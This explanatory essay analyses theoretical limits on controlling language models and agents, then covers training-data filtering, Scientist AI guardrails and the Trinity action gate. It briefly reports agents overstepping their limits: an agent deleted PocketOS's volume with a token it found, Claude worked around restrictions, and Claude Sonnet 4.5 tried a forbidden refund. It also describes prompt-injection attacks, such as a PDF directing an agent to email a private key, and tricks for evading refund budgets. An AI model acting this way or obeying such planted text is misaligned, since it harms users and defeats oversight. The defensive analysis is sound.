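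Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, call this the "discrete bottleneck". They also tested how well prompts control real language and image models. They call a model controllable over a set of results if a user can reach all of them from every starting context, and they found that models rarely met this standard, even on simple tasks. This is evidence that the theorem doesn't describe what users can do in practice. But a model can fail the test because one harmless result is out of reach, and an attacker may need only one harmful result from one context.

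An attacker also does not need to hit an exact vector. A model turns its final vector into a token by scoring every token in the vocabulary, so a region of vectors produces the same token. The theorem does not show whether typed prompts reach the region for a dangerous tool call, but they might do so even if they miss nearly every point in it.

A second gap comes from the way models write text. A language model produces one token, adds it to the input and continues. Jiang and Haghtalab study a version of this loop in which the model receives its own output vector as the next input, and they prove that it is not surjective even over two steps. Each layer adds only a bounded amount, so the second output *b*₂ can never be further than some fixed distance *C* from the first output *b*₁:

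‖*b*₂ − *b*₁‖ ≤ *C*

Any pair of vectors further apart than *C* is impossible. Jiang and Haghtalab call this limitation "arguably reassuring", but it is only slightly reassuring because it rules out pairs of vectors, not pairs of words. The most likely word depends mainly on a vector's direction, so two vectors can be close together and still represent different words.

They also tested GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with full access to the model and direct control of its embeddings. They chose 20 sentences from New York Times articles published in 2025, long after GPT-2 was trained, and 25 strings of random words. For each of the 45, they found an input that made GPT-2 produce it, taking about ten seconds per token. An attacker who can only send an agent an email or plant text on a web page has neither full access to the model nor direct control of its embeddings.

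### What an attacker gains

A proof that an input exists does not provide a way to find it. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that the search may be computationally intractable in the worst case. This does not reassure them much, because an attacker needs to succeed only on some targets, and the number of successful attacks on real models suggests that a lack of computing power rarely stops attackers.

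The attacker must also know the output in advance, which makes the result less alarming for ordinary text. Someone who already has a harmful paragraph learns nothing by making the model repeat it. Surjectivity also doesn't imply ability. The function that returns its input unchanged is surjective but contains no knowledge, so the theorem is no argument against removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Some risk remains, however, because control over part of an answer can influence what the model writes next.

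Actions are different because an attacker values them for what they do. Jiang and Haghtalab give the example of a robot or drone, where an attacker may know exactly which movement would cause a collision. They consider the humanoid robot controller from *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), a transformer that predicts the next action from the history of the robot's body-sensor readings and past actions. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that for almost any sequence of actions, some sequence of observations makes a controller of this design produce those actions.

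The proof builds the observations one at a time. The first action depends only on the first observation, and the stack of layers is surjective, so some first observation produces the desired first action. Once that observation is fixed, the second action depends only on the second observation, which the attacker can choose in the same way, and the same holds for each later action. This is consistent with the result about text generation because the robot receives a new observation before each action, whereas the text generator receives only its own previous output.

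The robotics theorem also has a practical gap, because it assumes that observations can be any vectors. A joint sensor reports values within a limited range, and those values depend on where the joint is. Jiang and Haghtalab suggest that the inputs could be a video clip shown to the robot. That would require a controller that uses a camera, but Radosavovic and colleagues' controller relies on sensors that measure the robot's own body. An attacker would have to falsify those readings or move the robot so that its sensors produce the required values.

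Like the robot, a software agent receives new input after each action, such as a web page or the result of a tool call, and the outputs that matter most are often short and predictable. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume was a single command in a documented format. An attacker who wants to send money to a certain account knows what the tool call should look like. Having to know the output in advance is therefore a much smaller obstacle to attacking an agent than to extracting secret information. But the agent reads text, so the robotics theorem does not apply to it directly.

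### Nonzero probability and surjectivity

A language model gives every token a probability above zero, which statisticians call full support, so it can in principle produce any output. But if a dangerous tool call takes ten tokens and each has a probability of one in a thousand, the model will produce the whole call with probability 10^−30. A builder who follows the likelihood-based rule can reasonably ignore a risk that small.

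Surjectivity is about how far someone who controls the input can raise the probability of a given output. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) makes a similar distinction. A well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence with some probability, but it counts as controllable only if, for each such sentence, some starting text makes that sentence almost certain. Many applications also have the model always choose the most likely token, so a token with a tiny probability never appears, even if the model has full support.

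Jiang and Haghtalab explain the connection with the formula that turns a final vector *b* into probabilities. Each token *i* has its own vector *h_i*, and its probability is proportional to exp(*b* · *h_i*), where the dot stands for multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose an input produces *b* = λ*h_i* for some positive number λ. The odds of token *i* against another token *j* are then

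exp(λ(*h_i* · *h_i* − *h_i* · *h_j*)) to 1

If the difference in the inner brackets is 0.5, then λ = 2 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and λ = 20 gives about 22,000 to 1. Because the stack is surjective, some input produces *b* whatever the value of λ. An input can therefore make a token nearly certain if that token's difference from every other token is positive.

Real models complicate this argument. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), a typical model normalizes its final vector before scoring the tokens, which puts the vector on the surface of a sphere. This limits λ, so an attacker can't push a token's probability arbitrarily close to 1. The token can still rank first if some point on the sphere gives it the highest score. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) shows that some tokens can never rank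 first, whatever the vector, but reports that such tokens are rare in real models.

### An earlier argument about typed prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had already proved a result about typed prompts, using assumptions about a model's behavior in place of assumptions about its design. They treat a model as a mixture of two components, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well:

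*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

*P* is the model's probability distribution over text, and α is the weight of the badly behaved component before any prompt. Each sentence has a behavior score between −1 and +1. Wolf and colleagues assume that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They also assume that the two components differ enough that each sentence of a suitable prompt is evidence for the bad one. β is the average strength of that evidence.

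A prompt then works like evidence in a trial. Each sentence that fits the bad component better than the good one shifts the model's behavior toward the bad component. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the average score below γ + ε, where ε is as small as the attacker likes, and that its length in sentences is

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Rarity is a weak defense because the required prompt length grows only logarithmically with it. With β = 5 and ε = 0.01, a bad component with a weight of one in a billion requires a prompt of about six sentences. If the component is a billion times rarer, the prompt needs only about four more. Choosing the best of *n* answers adds log *n* inside the brackets, so for *n* = 1,000 the attacker needs one or two extra sentences.

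These values of β and α are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated from Llama models, but the estimates are indirect. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for *P*₋. From their fitted curve, they predicted that the safety-trained chat model would change its behavior after about three sentences, close to what they observed. Adding an instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

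The theorem does not apply if α is exactly zero, which is a reason to remove a behavior completely if possible. A smaller α requires a longer prompt, so limiting prompt length could also help in theory. However, Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback lowers α but raises β, making bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out on purpose. In their experiments, β was about five times higher for the safety-trained model than for the original model.

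Wolf and colleagues' theorem covers prompts that people could type, but only for models that fit the mixture assumption. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem does not need that assumption and lets the attacker choose an exact output, but the attacker must control the embeddings. Neither theorem proves that every trained model has, for each tool call, a typed prompt that produces it, so a builder who assumes such a prompt exists does so as a precaution.

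### Results from 2026

Later proofs cover particular defenses. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. It proves that such a program cannot make every prompt safe if it also leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats very similar prompts in similar ways. For example, if prompts lay along a line, with every point below zero safe and zero itself at the threshold of danger, a program that left every point below zero in place and made no jumps would have to leave zero in place too.

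One prompt exactly at the threshold is a minor failure. Bhatt and colleagues prove that a whole region of prompts remains unsafe only under the additional condition that danger rises steeply enough near the threshold. They also state that the result does not cover training, output filters, fixed blocklists or human review. A gate that accepts a refund of $100 and rejects one of $100.01 makes the kind of jump that their theorem excludes.

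Pant and Lohani (2026) address prompt injection directly in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, asking whether a model can tell from its internal vectors if a piece of text came from a trusted source. The lowest possible error rate depends on how much the vectors from trusted and untrusted text overlap. If the two kinds of text are equally common, that rate is (1 − *TV*)/2, where *TV* is the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Even at *TV* = 0.98, the best possible method is wrong 1% of the time, and an attacker can aim for the cases where it fails.

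This limit applies only when the two sets of vectors overlap. Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that a transformer keeps the information needed to tell different prompts apart. So if an application marked every untrusted passage in a way that no attacker could imitate, the sets need not overlap, and Pant and Lohani's formula would no longer rule out a perfect answer. The model would still have to learn to use the mark correctly every time. Pant and Lohani limit their conclusion to systems that don't enforce separation between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

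*Emergence World* (2026), which describes a platform for testing groups of agents over long periods, concludes from Wolf and colleagues' theorem and related work that training and filtering make attacks harder but cannot guarantee safety by themselves. That is a reasonable summary, but the paper's description of the theorem leaves out the assumption that the good and bad components are distinguishable.

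### Training, filtering and clipping

Jiang and Haghtalab divide practical safety methods into "train-for-safety", which builds restrictions into the model's weights, and "filter-for-safety", which checks the model's outputs. Developers like training because it adds little delay, whereas a filter discards answers that have already taken time and computing power to generate. The theorem is evidence that training alone is not enough, though training can still make bad outputs rare in ordinary use and harder for an attacker to obtain.

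*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering harmful prompts and filtering harmful answers can both be very hard computationally. Such a filter has to judge what a text means, and that meaning may be hidden. To check a refund against a cap, by contrast, the application only has to compare two numbers.

The function *g(x)* = *x* + 3 sin *x* shows what such a check does. Suppose its output passes through a second function that clips it to the range from −1 to 1:

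clip(*z*) = max(−1, min(1, *z*))

The input 100.4 still makes *g* produce about 100, but the clip reduces the final result to 1. The theorem about *g* remains true, but no input can produce a final result above 1 or below −1, and nobody needs to know how *g* works to be sure of that. Unlike the normalization inside a transformer layer, the clip comes last and has no path around it. Anderson set the same condition for the reference monitor.

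Software for training robots already includes this function. In an example from *Action Wrappers*, a documentation page for the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium library, an agent chooses the action [5.0, −2.0, 0.0] and the wrapper executes [1.0, −1.0, 0]. Physical robots can have a similar limit. The network in *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* (2025) outputs target positions for the joints, and a separate controller converts them into motor torque. An engineer can cap the torque at the controller, whatever positions the network outputs.

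For a software agent, the counterpart is a gate that accepts only certain tool calls with certain arguments, as in the Trinity proposal discussed later. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem applies to the model's output, not to the gate, so a builder can accept that the model may request any action and still rule out some actions completely.

Everything inside the limit remains possible. A robot arm moving at a permitted speed can still hit someone, and a hundred permitted movements of one centimeter can carry it a meter. Refunds can add up in the same way, so an application that caps each one also needs to cap the total.

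## Limiting the model itself: filtered training data and AI that does not act

A gate limits what a model's output can cause but does not reduce the model's abilities. It protects only the systems behind it, and someone who downloads a model and runs it independently has no gate unless they build one. Some researchers therefore try to limit the model itself. One group kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and another wants to build an AI that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own.

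### Filtering out dangerous biology

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on data they choose. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never learned the dangerous material would resist such fine-tuning for longer.

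The filter has two stages. The first searches for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training data, are kept without further checks. A small classifier checks the rest and removes those it classifies as dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more blocklist terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

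O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, filtering the data for some of them. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. They tested the models on proxy knowledge, which is fairly harmless itself but close to what someone would need to make a biological weapon. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They observed no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

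The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

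The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing costs will not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain, and note that the proxy datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker who already has such data needs the model less, though the model might still help explain it.

### Later tests of filtering

Later work suggests that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens, so a useful document could stay in the training data without its medical passages. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth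 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, but they also lost a little knowledge of biology.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models of up to 3 billion parameters that work with protein sequences instead of English. Removing viral proteins from the training data hurt performance on those proteins more in larger models than in smaller ones. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, although larger models needed more computing power for this. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter the training text and also interrupt training with steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this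 way needed over twenty times as much medical fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with all these figures. It reports tests in which the weights of two *Deep Ignorance* models were rescaled without changing what the models compute. After the same short fine-tuning, the rescaled filtered model scored 8.7 percentage points higher on the biology test than the original filtered model. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model score 17.3 points lower. So resistance to fine-tuning depends partly on how the weights are scaled, and an attacker who has the weights can rescale them.

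All these models are small compared with the ones that run commercial agents. Companies also filter the data for their largest models, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that their published descriptions often omit how much they removed, which makes comparison difficult.

### Why an ignorant model can still print anything

These results are consistent with the surjectivity theorem, because an attacker who must already know an output to elicit it learns nothing from it. If a model picks the right letter on four-option questions only a quarter of the time, users learn nothing from its answers, even though some input would make it print the right letter.

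O'Brien and colleagues' "open-book" test shows that models trained on filtered data can still use facts they lack when those facts are supplied in the prompt. They made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, aiming for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract, and filtering combined with circuit breaking withstood more kinds of attack than either did alone. None of the models withstood fine-tuning followed by open-book questions.

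This weakness matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent with web search can look things up in every task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, also warns that retrieval tools can give a model abilities its developers kept out of training. But O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can give a model a search tool could search for the information themselves, so the model probably adds little. Their argument is fair for a single fact but less convincing for an agent that finds and combines dozens of papers, which the open-book test did not measure.

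A company that hosts its own model could use this weakness to its advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a database that the model can search only when it is working for a trusted user. The company could then grant or refuse each user the authority to use that knowledge, whereas an ability in the model's weights is available to everyone who uses the model.

### Abilities that are hard to separate

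Filtering the training data would not have saved PocketOS's database, because a coding agent has to know how to send requests to a hosting company, and deleting a volume takes much the same knowledge as creating one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises this difficulty for cybersecurity, where attack and defense are closely linked. A model that can find security flaws to repair can usually also find flaws to exploit.

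Models can also learn from small amounts of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English documents containing only occasional bits of French. They found that even a poor classifier can filter effectively if its threshold for removing text is lowered and the model gets enough training, but the lower threshold also removes more harmless text.

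Filtering also seems not to work on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for traits such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers had earlier found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. Working around a restriction, as Claude did on live websites, looks much more like a tendency than a fact.

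### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose keeping an AI's knowledge but removing its goals. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the means to act on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they fear most, such as escaping human control. Their system, Scientist AI, would be as intelligent as possible but have no goals, and it would output only probabilities.

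The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and weighs how probable each one is. An inference machine then takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and in effect averages over the theories:

*P(Y | X)* = Σ *P*(theory) × *P(Y | X*, theory)

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a storage volume, and *Y* is "this destroys live data". The world model gives a 90% probability to the theory that the volume holds only test data, which would make the chance of harm 0.1%. It gives 10% to the theory that the volume also holds live data, which would make the chance 99%. (The numbers are invented.) Averaging the two, weighted by their probabilities, gives about a 10% chance of harm. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 0.1%. Averaging helps only if the world model generates the second theory.

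Bengio and colleagues rely on two features of training to keep the AI from developing goals. First, the data distinguish "someone wrote *X*" from "*X* is true". Human writing often shows ambition and deceit, and the AI should learn to explain these as facts about the writers instead of imitating them. Second, training rewards the AI for explaining a fixed set of data and never for what happens after it answers. If it were rewarded when its forecasts came true, it could benefit from making the world more predictable.

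A predictor without goals can still change events. A published election forecast may influence the election, and several different forecasts could each come true if published. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. This keeps the forecast's own influence out of the answer, but the answer describes a world in which the forecast stayed secret, which may not be the world the user wanted to know about.

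### A predictor as a gate

Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and reject the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. In the example above, a threshold of 1% would block the deletion. A guardrail that took a rule's purpose into account might also have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, where the written rule covered only git commands.

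This guardrail plays the role of Anderson's reference monitor, but it applies likelihood-based permission to one action at a time. It also cannot easily meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to test completely, because Bengio and colleagues require it to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Otherwise, the agent might find a way around it. A simple rule such as a refund cap needs no intelligence, but it cannot determine whether an email is defamatory.

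Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offer a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. In simplified notation, their bound is

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialized predictors by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The researchers do not measure *R* or *C* for a working system, but they argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers or very large errors, and that *C* is small because training never rewards a predictor for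 causing harm.

The bound leaves out much of what can go wrong with today's agents. It does not cover honest, isolated mistakes, and a single mistaken estimate could let an agent delete a database. It also does not cover deliberate misuse, and adversarial queries and prompt injection are left for future work. If the guardrail reads the same web page as the agent, an attacker may be able to write text that lowers the guardrail's estimate of the risk.

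### What LawZero has built

In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop the idea with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' systems.

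The 2026 safety argument sets requirements for the important step of separating claims from facts, but gives no finished algorithm for it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail in the short term. They acknowledged that such a model is not perfectly reliable and might carry over humanlike agency from the text it learned to imitate.

### When software acts on the answers

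The idea of an AI that only answers questions is older than Scientist AI. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a passage from the early 2010s in which Holden Karnofsky contrasted tools with agents. Both calculate which action would best serve some aim. A tool then displays the result, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always choose the tool version.

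A language model is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but a short program that executes its output as commands turns it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues concede that this would work with Scientist AI too. A user could keep asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, have software carry out each answer, and feed the results into the next question. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, but someone running their own copy could leave this guardrail out. The researchers add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

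A tool that honestly looks for the best plan might also recommend letting it act. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the owner's resources as effectively as possible, and the AI may be the most effective of these resources.

### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern expects users to prefer agents even if tools are safer, partly because people are slow. If a person's review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. More generally, if review takes a fraction *h* of the time, the speedup can't exceed 1/*h*. As the AI improves, the person accounts for most of the delay and may start to add more errors than they catch. Gwern writes that in chess played by human-computer teams, the humans eventually lost games through mistakes as trivial as a misclick.

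Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run. He adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can just answer wherever action does not help. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. The agent at PocketOS could have stopped and asked, but did not. The proof also covers only the best performance each kind of system could reach, not the harm it might do before reaching it.

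Bengio and colleagues dispute that science needs agents. Their system could estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce uncertainty, and people would then carry out the best ones. This answers part of Gwern's second argument, because the predictor gets well-chosen data without acting. The system wouldn't help a customer who wants an email sent or a flight booked. Bengio largely agrees with Gwern about the economics, calling the pressure to automate work and reduce costs "irresistible" (Fortune, 2026). Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents.

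Bengio now wants to build agents as well. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview summary, reports that he believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. It also mentions critics who doubt that the approach is so sound in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) assigns actions such as searching and using tools to separate code that people can audit, with the guardrail in front. It also says that the published safety case does not cover larger agents built this way. Whoever writes that code must still decide which actions it can carry out.

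## A fixed list of actions behind a gate: the Trinity proposal

Bhattarai and Vu, who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, propose that builders list every action an agent can cause before the agent runs. Their design, the Trinity Defense Architecture, makes the worst-case assumption that the model is untrusted and may propose anything. A gate, which is a small program with no language model in it, decides what happens to each proposal. They had in mind AI research assistants that read strangers' papers and can access unpublished data. An agent has what they call the "Lethal Trifecta" if it reads untrusted material, can access private data and can act on outside systems. Without a gate, such an agent is secure only if attackers can't find an input that works.

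### The finite action calculus

The gate works from a specification that Bhattarai and Vu call a finite action calculus. It has four parts:

- Action types are a finite list of named actions, such as Refund or SendEmail.
- Parameter types fix the kind of value each argument may take, such as an amount of money or a document number.
- Policy predicates are yes-or-no tests, such as whether an amount is at most £50.
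- The authorization function, σ, takes an action, its arguments and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". The context includes the user's identity and the labels on any data involved.

For every action, the model picks from the list and fills in the arguments, and the gate then computes σ. If the result is "allow", trusted software called an adapter turns the action into a request to the mail server or payment system. The model never writes that request. At PocketOS, the agent wrote its own request to the hosting company, using a token it had found. Under Trinity, it could have deleted the volume only if the list had included volume deletion or something as general as a shell.

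Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, already sells a gate of this kind, announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It runs outside the agent's code and checks each request the agent sends to its tools. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that the gate denies any request that no rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this default.

### Labels and separate components

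Trinity also controls where information may go. It labels documents, stored memories and tool results, and ranks the labels, for instance from untrusted through internal to confidential. If ℓ(*x*) is the label on some data and ℓ(*d*) is the label on its destination, the data may move only if

ℓ(*x*) ⊑ ℓ(*d*)

The destination's confidentiality level must be at least as high as the data's. A confidential result cannot go into a public chat unless someone first declassifies it, a separate action that leaves a record.

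Bhattarai and Vu describe a research group whose agent keeps shared notes on methods that work. One member's crystallography experiments end up in the notes. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent, trying to be useful, reveals the direction of the unpublished work. No attack is involved. With labels, the gate would by default block copying one user's material into notes that everyone can read.

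In the Trinity proposal's other main example, an attacker hides instructions in a PDF for the agent to email out the user's private login key. The model may well propose the email, but the gate denies it because the key is confidential and nobody has declassified it. Another rule could stop the attack earlier by blocking the agent from reading confidential data straight after untrusted input unless the user confirms.

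When a model summarizes a confidential report, software cannot reliably tell which words of the summary came from the report, so the cautious choice is to label the whole summary confidential. Bhattarai and Vu accept that labels can spread too far and make the agent less useful. They propose letting people declassify more, but this gives people more decisions to make and more chances to approve the wrong thing.

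Privilege separation, the remaining part of the design, divides the agent into a planner and a worker. The planner reads untrusted material and proposes actions but cannot execute them. The worker executes approved actions through the gate and sees only summaries or extracted fields, not the original documents. An attacker who completely controls the planner still has to get each action past σ.

### Theorem 3.3: separating commands from data

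Bhattarai and Vu support the design with two theorems. Theorem 3.3 concerns a limit of training. It assumes that trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model in a single stream of tokens, and that the system decides which parts are commands using only the content of the tokens and the model's own computation. Under these assumptions, for any learned method of telling commands from data, an attacker can write content that makes the system treat untrusted text as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability".

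The argument is that an attacker can copy the features a model uses to recognize instructions, such as a marker or a tone of authority. Processors avoid a similar problem by checking whether a region of memory is executable before running its contents.

The theorem is mathematically weak because a "non-zero" probability can be far too small for a builder to worry about. The proof is also only a sketch. Bhattarai and Vu assert that an attacker can cross any learned boundary, but they don't derive it. Neither weakness undermines the narrower claim they need, that training alone cannot guarantee separation.

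Pant and Lohani reach a similar conclusion with more explicit assumptions. They require a model's decisions about tools to depend on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded, so a request should get the same treatment in plain English as in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). Training covers only finitely many of the infinitely many encodings an attacker could choose. They list designs that their theorem does not cover, including an external program that authorizes tool calls.

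Builders can also relax the assumptions by changing the model itself. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so that a word has one vector as an instruction and a different one as data. If the application decides which tokens to rotate, an attacker cannot undo the rotation by changing the text. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way separated instructions from data much better and resisted more prompt injections, even without safety training. Theorem 3.3 does not rule out perfect separation in such a model, but good benchmark scores do not guarantee it.

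### Theorem 4.1: what the gate guarantees

According to Theorem 4.1, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is missing from the list or that σ denies. The theorem assumes that σ is deterministic, contains no language model, has no coding errors and checks every action. Bhattarai and Vu present it as a guarantee about authorization, and it does not cover how the model will behave.

The theorem nearly restates its assumptions, since a program that executes only what σ allows will not execute what σ denies. It is still useful because it shows a builder exactly what to check. Besides σ, that includes the software that reads the model's proposals, the software that attaches labels, and the adapters.

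Suppose a policy limits refunds to 5,000 pence (£50), and the adapter passes the number 5,000 to a payment system that expects pounds. The customer receives £5,000 even though σ worked correctly.

Formal proof can reduce this risk. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for agents, with an interpreter written in the proof checker Lean. The machine-checked theorems cover this interpreter, which calls the model, so their guarantees about information flow apply to every agent written in the language. A builder would still have to trust everything outside the proof, including the tools.

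A proof about the gate also cannot show that a policy is the one its owner wanted. In an example from AWS's documentation, the requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule meant to enforce it permits only amounts below $500, so a customer owed exactly $500 would get nothing. This mistake is harmless, but a gate would just as reliably enforce a rule that permitted too much.

Bhattarai and Vu set targets for Trinity and do not report measurements. A successful version would execute no forbidden actions on standard tests, wrongly block fewer than 5% of legitimate ones, lower the rate of completed tasks by less than 10% and take under 50 milliseconds to authorize an action. (Two experiments described later measure what enforced limits do in practice.)

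### Four hundred permitted refunds

Suppose a shop lets its customer service agent issue refunds of up to £50 each. If the gate and the adapter work, a £5,000 refund is impossible, whatever the model outputs, even if someone has tricked it. But σ still allows 400 refunds of £50, which total £20,000. At one refund every ten seconds, that takes a little over an hour.

A cumulative budget closes this gap. The gate keeps a running total *S* of the day's refunds and allows a new refund *r* only if

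*r* ≤ 50 and *S* + *r* ≤ 1,000

The cap alone limits each refund to £50 but lets an attacker choose how many to issue. With the budget, the agent can issue twenty full refunds a day and the gate denies the twenty-first, so the worst loss is £1,000 a day, or £3,000 if nobody notices for three days.

The shop has to choose the budget carefully. If legitimate refunds usually come to £600 a day, £1,000 leaves reasonable room, but refunds for a faulty batch of kettles could use it up by lunchtime. An attacker could also exhaust the budget on purpose, and real customers would then have to wait until a person raised it. That delay would harm the shop much less than losing £20,000.

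A budget also requires the gate to keep a running total. Cedar, the language in AWS's sample refund rule, cannot do this because it evaluates each request separately. In 2026 AWS released an extension called Dogwood, whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's warning about simultaneous requests. If three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 limit, a rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished yet. A rule that adds up requests denies the third. In the shop, an agent could get the whole £20,000 past a budget that counts only completed refunds by sending 400 requests at once. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) treats this as a research problem, because the total must still be correct when the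 payment goes through, which may be some time after the gate checked it.

The total must also cover the right period and the right accounts. In AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, each budget applies to a single session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, so it can reset the count by starting a new session. AWS warns that its similar limit on the number of calls does not protect against a determined caller. Twenty sessions with a £1,000 budget each would bring the shop's total back to £20,000. Keeping one total across all sessions in the payment system would avoid this.

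InfoQ reports that Dogwood's history-based rules cannot use the automated reasoning tools that check Cedar policies for mistakes. The shop gets a rule that limits its losses much better but is harder to verify, which makes it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be simple enough to test completely.

### Who receives the money

A budget limits how much money leaves but not where it goes. *ToolFence* (2026) describes an attack in which a planted message tells the agent to use the expected payment tool with a different account. The action type is unchanged, so a gate that checks only action types will let the payment through.

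*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) tests a similar case in a simulated shop. The shop required refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, and the agent's instructions included this rule. When a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund through PayPal, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, tried to issue it. The researchers then wrote the rule as a condition on the refund tool, checked against the order record before the tool runs.

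Some rules depend on facts that nobody knows when the task begins. *Sapien* (2026) considers a user who says "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list that permits reading transactions and sending money would let the agent pay anybody. A tighter policy makes the agent read the transactions first, then permits a payment only if the recipient is a sender in those transactions and the amount also appears there.

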